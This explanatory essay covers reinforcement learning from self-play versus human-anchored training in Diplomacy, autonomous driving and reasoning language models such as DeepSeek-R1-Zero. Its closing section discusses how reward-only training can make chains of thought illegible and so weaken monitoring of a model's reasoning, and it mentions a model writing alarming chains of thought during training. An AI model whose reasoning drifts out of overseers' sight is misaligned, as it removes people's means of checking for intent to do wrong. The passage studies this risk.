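Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee that a self-taught program plays well with people in games that involve cooperation. Their clearest example is language. Programs that developed their own way of talking to each other would almost certainly not develop English.

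The problem also appears in games without conversation. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on a few hints from their partners, so they need a shared understanding of what each hint means. Bakhtin and colleagues cite two studies in which programs that learned Hanabi by self-play did poorly with people or human-like partners. Carroll and colleagues (2019) found that self-taught programs in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, worked much better with copies of themselves than with people. Programs that had trained with an imitation of human players did better with people than the self-taught ones did.

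Some researchers have tried to fix this without human data. One method, called other-play, relabels things that the rules treat alike, such as the colours of Hanabi cards, so that a convention based on an arbitrary label doesn't help in training. In another, the learner practises with many different self-taught partners, including half-trained ones. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that such methods had some success in simplified settings but had not matched people in large cooperative games. These methods can make a program less dependent on arbitrary choices, but it can't learn that people pull right on the narrow road by practising with the rules alone, because the rules don't include that fact.

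### A game in which equally strong programs can't play together

The best evidence of incompatible conventions comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, which forbids messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

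One unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order names exactly the move that the other player makes. Two players who both want to attack a third must still guess who will attack, who will support, and where. Although only one player can win and the total score is fixed, the game is partly cooperative because two players can gain together at the expense of a third. The two-player guarantee therefore does not hold.

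*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier program, DORA, trained without human games or shaped rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to examine, so DORA's network proposes about 50 plausible ones for each player. The program calculates an approximate equilibrium among these, then trains the network to propose the moves in that equilibrium and to predict its value. To find good moves that the network would overlook, the program also makes random changes to the orders of neighbouring units and keeps any that do better.

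The team first tested this method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy website, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is much harder to play. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

However, DORA had not reached the equilibrium. A second program, trained only to beat it, won 90.5% of their games. No human player found such a reliable way to win, even though they could all practise against DORA as often as they liked.

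For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with two programs that had learned from people, DipNet and SearchBot. DipNet imitates human players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which starts with a network trained to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn's moves, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards. In 116 anonymous games against people, its average score was 26.6%, compared with one seventh, or 14.3%, for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 players on the site.

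The table shows the average score of one program playing among six copies of another. The last row shows a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play from a human starting point.

| One copy of | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (two separately trained DORAs) |
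| Self-play from a human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A single DORA scored 11.0% among six SearchBots, below an equal share, so SearchBot's 1.1% among six DORAs is hard to explain by DORA simply being the better player. DORA did score above an equal share among six DipNets, so it had some ability to play with programs that had learned from people, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents.

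The two DORAs provide the most convincing evidence. They used the same method and differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, yet each did very badly among six copies of the other. They had probably learned different conventions, since a lack of skill can't explain that result.

Bakhtin and colleagues later organised a tournament in which DORA played 50 games, each with six humans. Its average score was 13%, about an equal share among seven players, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of these games without knowing which program had played. One wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". Another noted that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

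### Why a human starting point isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to train the program on human games first and then let it improve by self-play. The last row of the table shows that this helped a great deal. But the team got that result only by stopping training early and by freezing the human-trained network that proposed moves during the training games. With that network frozen, the program's score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. When the team let the network change too, the score was only 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

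On the narrow road, a human starting point would have been enough. If the copies begin by pulling right 98% of the time, pulling right is by far the better choice, and practice strengthens the habit. Human play in Diplomacy is less stable because people leave many small gains untaken. Suppose people often leave a border unguarded as a sign of trust. One copy learns that it gains by attacking there. The others then learn to guard the border, and an unguarded border is no longer a sign of trust among them. Each change alters which moves are best for the other copies, so the group can move far from human play even though each change was an improvement at the time.

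After the first update, training no longer depends on how people play. The reward is based on supply centres, and the program's partners are copies of itself that are also drifting from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues measured this drift by how often a program's preferred orders matched those in about 630 human games held out of training. Programs without an anchor to human play moved away from it as training went on, whether they had started from human games or from scratch.

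### How an anchor chooses between conventions

An anchor policy limits this drift, because the penalty for leaving it applies throughout training. Write τ(a) for the probability that a clone of human players gives to action a, and Q(a) for the action's expected value, given what the other players do. The learner looks for probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ).

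Here λ plays the part of the earlier β. To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. The total changes in proportion to the difference between the two actions in the quantity

Q(a) − λ · log( π(a) / τ(a) ).

If this quantity were higher for one action than for another, moving probability towards it would help. At the best policy, it must therefore equal the same constant c for every action. Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) · exp((Q(a) − c)/λ), and since c is the same for all actions,

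π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ).

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer action is worth 1 more. With λ = 1, the odds of the rarer action are (0.1/0.9) × e ≈ 0.30, so the policy chooses it 23% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × e⁵ ≈ 16.5, so the policy chooses it 94% of the time. If the two actions are worth the same, the exponential factors cancel and the policy keeps the human 90:10 split, however small λ is.

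On the narrow road, this is enough to settle the convention, because the human data only has to create an initial preference for one side, which the reward then strengthens. Suppose that the clone pulls right 90% of the time and that the copies haven't settled on a side, so both sides are worth 0.5. The anchored policy then copies the clone and pulls right 90% of the time. Against partners who do that, right is worth 0.9 and left 0.1, and with λ = 0.2 the policy moves to pulling right 99.8% of the time.

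If the clone never takes an action, then τ(a) = 0 and the formula means the policy never takes it either, however valuable it is. In practice, a neural network gives every action at least a tiny probability, and a large enough advantage can overcome that low probability.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues used this rule in a Diplomacy program called Diplodocus. They trained the anchor on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the higher-rated half of players. Diplodocus then learned by self-play much as DORA had, but it included the penalty when calculating each turn's equilibrium.

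Diplodocus draws λ at random for each player while it works out what might happen, because a single λ would treat everyone as departing from typical play to the same degree. This prepares it for opponents who play almost exactly like the clone and for others who calculate carefully. For its own move, it uses a very small λ of 0.0001 (0.01 on the first turn, which makes its openings more varied and more human). An action that raises the expected score by one percentage point becomes only about 1.1 times as likely relative to the alternatives when λ is 0.1, but the same gain practically decides the choice when λ is 0.0001. The anchor therefore mostly affects what Diplodocus expects of other players, and its own moves are close to the best reply it can find.

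The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, had average scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each. Only two people averaged higher, and one of them played two games and the other played one. In a rating that corrected for opponents and starting countries, the two versions ranked first and third.

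The margins of error, about 4 percentage points, are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, one of whom averaged 25% over 13 games. Each expert who reviewed the games chose one of the two Diplodocus versions as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. One expert called the version with the wider range of λ "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

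For comparison, a program called BRBot, which learned the best reply to opponents who behave exactly like the clone, averaged 23% in the tournament. In games among programs, where the margins were much smaller, it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a clone makes blunders that people rarely make, so a program trained only against clones learns to rely on those blunders. The anchored players in Diplodocus's training keep human conventions but correct the worst mistakes.

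### Half an hour of human driving

Diplodocus used tens of thousands of games, but it was unclear how many of them the anchor required. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data an anchor needs for driving. *SPACeR* had already tied self-play to a model of human driving, but that model had learned from all 500,000 training scenes in a public collection of recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo.

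Cornelisse and colleagues trained small clones on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving from the same collection. Each scene lasts 9 seconds, so 200 scenes make half an hour. They used only the path of Waymo's own car, which an expert human was driving. They then froze each clone and used it as the anchor for a new policy, which learned by self-play starting from random behaviour. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

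In the main test, the policy drove one car in 10,000 new scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The recorded cars can't react and sometimes run into the test car from behind, so the study separately counts "at-fault" collisions, in which the other vehicle is in front and the test car is moving towards it. The imitation learner in the comparison, SMART, is a larger network that learned only from recorded traffic.

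| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
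| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human data, the anchored policy caused a third as many collisions as self-play alone, and fewer than half as many as imitation with about 2,500 times as much data. Ten minutes was too little because total collisions rose. Beyond 30 minutes, the at-fault rates differed by less than their margins of error.

In the same table, cars with the 30-minute anchor left the road more than twice as often as those trained by self-play alone, which cancelled out the reduction in collisions. Both groups reached their destinations without any collision or road departure in about 97% of scenes. With 30 hours of data, the figure rose to 97.6%. The 30-minute anchor can still be worthwhile, since hitting another road user is often worse than crossing the edge of the road.

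The anchor, a clone trained on 30 minutes of data, completed only 37% of the scenes on its own. The policy learned nearly all its skill from self-play, and the clone mainly influenced how the policy used that skill.

### Slower driving and milder crashes

Pure self-play produced fast, aggressive drivers that squeezed through narrow gaps. They took 3.8 seconds on average to finish a scene, while the anchored drivers took 6.4 seconds. This is partly because training discounts later rewards, by 1% per tenth of a second in this study. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is therefore worth 0.68 points and after 6.4 seconds only 0.53, which unintentionally favours speed.

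With the anchor, the cars matched the recorded drivers' pace and path more closely. Their average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and their sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the study's videos, the anchored cars also kept a greater distance, avoided cutting in, and gave way at junctions.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in collisions came from human conventions and how much from slower driving. If slower driving explains most of it, a better reward might reduce collisions as much without human data.

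Slower driving may also have made the collisions milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision changed the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injuries. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The share of collisions with speed changes above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% of 213 collisions (about 50) to 2.0% of 62 (about one). The reported average change fell less, from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the 2.10 can't be right if the reported shares above 5 and 15 miles per hour are, because they imply an average of at least 2.5 metres per second.

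A policy can drive more like people and still cause more collisions. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, self-play alone scored 0.680 and the anchored policy scored 0.725, which did not improve with more than 30 minutes of data. SMART, trained on the full collection, scored highest at 0.755 but caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy.

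### A penalty in the other direction

The driving study uses KL(τ ‖ π) as its penalty, instead of the KL(π ‖ τ) used in Diplodocus. The Diplodocus penalty averages over the learner's actions and mainly penalises the learner for doing things that people hardly ever do. The reversed version averages over the clone's actions and mainly penalises the learner for giving up things that people do.

For a single decision, the same reasoning as before now gives

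π(a) = λ · τ(a) / ( c − Q(a) ),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with anchor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy chooses the better but rarer action 32% of the time at λ = 1 and 82% of the time at λ = 0.2. The original penalty gave 23% and 94%. At the study's own setting of λ = 0.075, the reversed penalty would still leave almost 7% for the common human action, while the original would leave practically nothing.

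The reversed penalty is also more lenient towards actions that people never took in the data. The original penalty becomes infinite if the learner uses such an action at all, whereas the reversed one penalizes the learner only for taking probability away from human actions. This seems sensible when the anchor has learned from half an hour of driving, because a car will sometimes need to do something that wasn't in that data. Cornelisse and colleagues say that they don't yet fully understand how their policies overcome the anchor's mistakes.

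### What the driving tests leave open

The results are less impressive in difficult traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the test car's path crossed those of other road users most often. Here the policies with 30 minutes and 3 hours of data caused collisions in 2.6% and 2.8% of runs, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for SMART with 52 days of data. The paper says the anchored policies keep the same advantage over SMART in these scenes, but its results table shows no such advantage in at-fault collisions. The anchored policies did finish the task without a collision or leaving the road far more often, in about 93% of runs compared with 43% for SMART.

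Recorded traffic also doesn't react to the test car. A recorded driver never brakes for it, waves it through or takes advantage of its caution, so the test can't show whether two drivers would understand each other. Policies trained against recorded traffic caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of such tests, a lower rate than any in the table, but did worse with copies of themselves. The test may therefore partly measure familiarity with traffic that doesn't react.

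In another test on the difficult scenes, the other cars followed simple rules for keeping their distance and could brake. Self-play alone caused collisions in 3.8% of runs, compared with 2.8% with the 30-minute anchor and 3.6% with the 3-hour one. Each figure has a margin of about 0.4 points, so the anchor's benefit is much less certain here. Nobody in the study drove alongside the policies.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human data. The policies practised in up to 50,000 scenes taken from 125 hours of recordings, which supplied the maps and every road user's starting position, starting speed and destination. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 practice scenes, the at-fault rate was 14% instead of 0.7%. This data is easier to collect than demonstrations because it doesn't record how people drove between start and finish, but it still shows where real traffic goes.

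Half an hour of data may be enough for driving because most of these scenes are simple and involve few conventions. Diplomacy players face far more possible actions, and a convention may depend on what several players did many turns ago. Nobody seems to have tested how few games Diplodocus needs, so the difference between 200 short scenes and 46,000 games is weak evidence of how much data each task requires.

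### Writing the conventions into the reward

Developers can also use a more detailed reward instead of demonstrations, as they did for Gigaflow, a large self-play driving system from 2025. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variations in its training conditions to produce cautious and natural driving.

An engineer who writes a reward has to notice that a convention matters and describe it correctly, which is easy to get wrong, as the red-light loophole in Sisask and colleagues' reward showed. A clone can pick up habits that nobody has thought to describe, such as how large a gap drivers leave before pulling out. But it also copies bad habits, and if drivers in a new city behave differently, the developers need new recordings. With a written reward, they can find and change the term that no longer fits.

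The driving study shows that a small set of demonstrations can replace much of the tuning, but not which approach produces better drivers, because it reports no results for Gigaflow on its tests. The two approaches can also be combined. One improvement Cornelisse and colleagues suggest for difficult traffic is a Gigaflow technique in which some simulated drivers can't see certain other road users, so the rest have to learn to be careful around drivers who may not have noticed them.

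## What changes when language models learn to reason from rewards instead of human examples?

A language model can practise reasoning on maths problems with known answers, much as a Go program can learn from the results of its games. A computer can check each final answer and reward the model when it is correct, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained.

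The "Zero" means that the company applied RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. According to Guo and colleagues, this material contained so much reasoning that the model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned some of its reasoning from them.

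Reinforcement learning (RL) was practical because the base model could already solve some problems and so earn rewards from the beginning. Before RL training, it solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

### How R1-Zero learned

For each question, the current model writes 16 separate answers. A program rewards each one for accuracy, by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the model's code against tests. It also rewards format, by checking that the reasoning and the answer each stand between the right markers. Nothing in the reward depends on how the reasoning goes. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives each answer an advantage:

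advantage = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and a correct answer earns 1 point. If four are correct, the average score is 0.25, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

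The objective also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, but with a weight of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. Unlike the fixed anchor in Diplodocus, this reference changed during training, so the penalty could slow the model's changes but not keep it close to human writing.

The model generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions in each step. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. When the team sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%.

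The answers also became much longer. Words that signal checking or doubt, such as "verify", "mistake" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that the model taught itself to reconsider its work. However, at step 8,200 they raised the maximum answer length from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the change.

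Guo and colleagues argue that human examples would have held the model back, partly because a model that imitates people has trouble outperforming them. People also tend to leave out their checks and second thoughts when they write out a solution, so a model that imitates finished solutions gets few examples of how to catch its own mistakes.

### What R1 put back

R1-Zero was a strong problem-solver but an awkward product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Its training had covered only tasks such as maths, programming and logic, so it was also weak at general writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages to fix this:

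1. The team fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example answers with a conversational, human-like style of reasoning.
2. It applied RL as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
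4. It applied RL again, now also with rewards from networks that judge helpfulness and safety.

The table gives the scores, in per cent, of R1-Zero and of the second model after each stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
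| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions, answering general requests and programming. The two are about equal on AIME, but R1-Zero is nine points ahead on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and four points ahead on GPQA's science questions. These leads give some support to the claim that example answers limit a model's performance. But R1-Zero's training also used about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1, so the extra training may explain its higher scores.

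The intermediate stages are evidence against a strong version of the claim. In stage 1, training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made through millions of attempts. In stage 3, the team went back to the base model and trained it only to copy example answers, most of which came from a model that had itself learned by RL. The resulting model scored 78.1%, slightly more than R1-Zero. Imitation worked well with better examples, so if human examples do limit a model, the reason is probably what they leave out.

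The extra reward in stage 2 is simple:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

The reward is the share of words in the right language, so a chain of reasoning with 20 of its 200 words in the wrong language gets 0.9. To measure the reward's effect, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Making the reasoning more readable in this way left the model about as good at maths and slightly worse at programming, at least in a model of this size.

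### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A score of 77.9% doesn't show whether R1-Zero can solve problems that its base model could not. The base model might have been able to solve most of them already, but only once in twenty attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with other models by allowing many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

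1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model gives up an approach that rarely worked. The average score for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the RL model will solve only A. The base model's average score is higher once each model gets seven or more attempts.

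Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual problems, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts kept falling.

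A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. In one set, the base model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The researchers also checked the probability the base model assigns to the RL model's answers, and these looked like the answers the base model was already most likely to write. That check used only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

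Imitation did better on this measure. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while RL, as developers then practised it, mostly made existing ones more reliable.

This seems to conflict with the results in Go, where RL took programs far beyond the human games they started from. One difference is that GRPO has no search like AlphaGo's to improve on the network's own choices. It can reward only answers the model already produces, so if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a correct one less than 2% of the time. Yue and colleagues also suggest that current methods explore too little of the vast number of possible texts, and they leave open whether much longer training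 would change the result.

### The replies

In contrast, Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL does find solutions the base model cannot reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says this claim depends on unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. It reports a rough consensus that RL mainly improves selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the base model's ability.

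Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. During training, a model usually writes only 8 or 16 answers per question. If one of 8 is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably near 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model's answers on a few favoured approaches, which makes other problems harder to solve. A falling average could therefore hide real gains on some problems.

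Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard set of maths problems for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

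Chance may account for some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it may seem unable to solve a problem that it occasionally can. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on questions it had answered wrong all 8 times, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Since there were no correct answers to reinforce, the training presumably made the usual wrong approaches less likely and so made others more likely.

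*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from the opposite direction. The problems most at risk are those the base model rarely solves, because a few samples will usually miss the correct approach and training may then remove it. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and training freely on the rest.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by making the individual steps of a solution more reliable. As a hypothetical example, if a proof needs 40 correct steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1.6 million attempts. If RL raises that rate to 95%, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts, so it can now write proofs that it would almost never have written before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

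So the two camps disagree partly about what counts as new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models doing arithmetic and found that RL changed which outputs they were likely to produce, but not how they represented errors in their reasoning. This is consistent with RL making existing skills more reliable, but it doesn't rule out that reliable small skills combine into solutions nobody could have sampled from the base model. For users, a model that succeeds once in eight attempts is far more useful than one that succeeds once in a million.

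### Learning a rule or memorising answers

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared what happens after each kind of training when the task changes slightly. They started from an 11-billion-parameter model that could read text and images. After some initial fine-tuning, they trained one copy further on example answers and another by RL with the same amount of computation.

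In one task, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It trained with compass directions, such as "north", and then had to use relative ones, such as "left". The table shows results under the new rules, measured by solved hands in the card game and correct steps in the navigation task.

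| Task | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The same happened when only the appearance changed. When models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, RL raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2% and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When models trained on routes in New York were tested in cities around the world, RL raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8% and SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

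The paper's title overstates these results. In the card game, the RL model still failed about 85% of hands under the new rule. The SFT model's drop in navigation, from 80.8% to 1.3%, is too large to be a loss of spatial skill alone. A model that has seen thousands of answers like "north" and none like "left" may keep giving compass directions regardless of the prompt. More varied examples might have prevented this. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) follows a similar idea and proposes narrowing the gap between RL and SFT by filtering the SFT examples.

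RL also depended on SFT in this study. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, every RL run failed, because the base model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. DeepSeek's much larger base model didn't have this problem. Too much SFT was also harmful, because RL could not correct a model that had already overfit to the training rule.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage skills a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do maths, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. They used both RL and SFT, each under dozens of settings, then tested skills unrelated to the new task, such as general knowledge for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. When RL and SFT models did equally well on the new task, the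 RL models had kept almost all their old skills, while the SFT models had lost many. The difference was largest in maths.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its original behaviour on the new task, measured by KL divergence. To find out why, the team built a small example in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time and odd digits the rest. The smallest correction removes the odd answers and scales up the others, to 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". RL tends towards this kind of solution because it chooses among answers the network already gives. SFT moves the network towards the labels the developer picked, and if the label for even pictures is always "0", the network has to change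 far more than the task requires.

The team then calculated which labels would require the least change and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL. The choice of examples therefore mattered more than the training method, as it had in the third stage of R1's training.

These results are for small models, and KL divergence explained less of the variation in forgetting in the language models (71%) than in the digit example (96%). Still, the results suggest a connection with the pass@k dispute that neither group of researchers draws. RL trains the model on its own answers, which keeps it close to where it started. This protects old skills but also makes it hard for the model to reach solutions it would never have written before training.

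### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero had no human solutions to copy, but it still trained on problems with known answers that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed these problems too in *Absolute Zero*, where one language model both invents problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the output the program gives. The model sees two of these and has to work out the third. It predicts the output of a given program and input, looks for an input that would make a given program produce a given output, or writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter runs the code to check that each invented problem works and that each answer is right.

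The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. It attempts each new problem several times, and the reward for having proposed it is

0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and otherwise 1 − the share of attempts that succeed.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for inventing a problem that it solves in one attempt out of eight, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven out of eight. As the model improves, its old problems stop producing reward and it has to invent harder ones, much as a Go program's opponent gets stronger in self-play.

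Zhao and colleagues report that their model scored an average of 1.8 percentage points higher on maths and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Training on code also improved maths scores, by 10.9 and 15.2 points for two 7-billion-parameter models. Larger models gained more overall, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

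The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "zero data", but the models were pretrained on data, and people chose the three kinds of problem. The method also needs a reliable checker that is easy to run, which exists for short programs but not for an essay or a medical diagnosis. During training, a version based on Meta's Llama model occasionally wrote chains of thought that alarmed the team, which noticed them because it could read them.

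### Reasoning that people can't read

If training rewards only the final answer, a chain of thought that mixes English and Chinese earns as much as one in clear English that reaches the same answer, so nothing stops the model from drifting away from how people write. DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward showed this drift directly. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) describes reasoning that readers couldn't follow in other models trained by RL.

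Readable reasoning is useful for safety because people, or other AI systems, can check it for signs that a model intends to do something wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a new and fragile opportunity. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the opportunity exists partly because a model needs its chain of thought to solve difficult tasks, so it can't easily leave out the important steps. Changes in RL rewards could end this opportunity, as could new designs in which the model reasons more in internal numbers and less in words.

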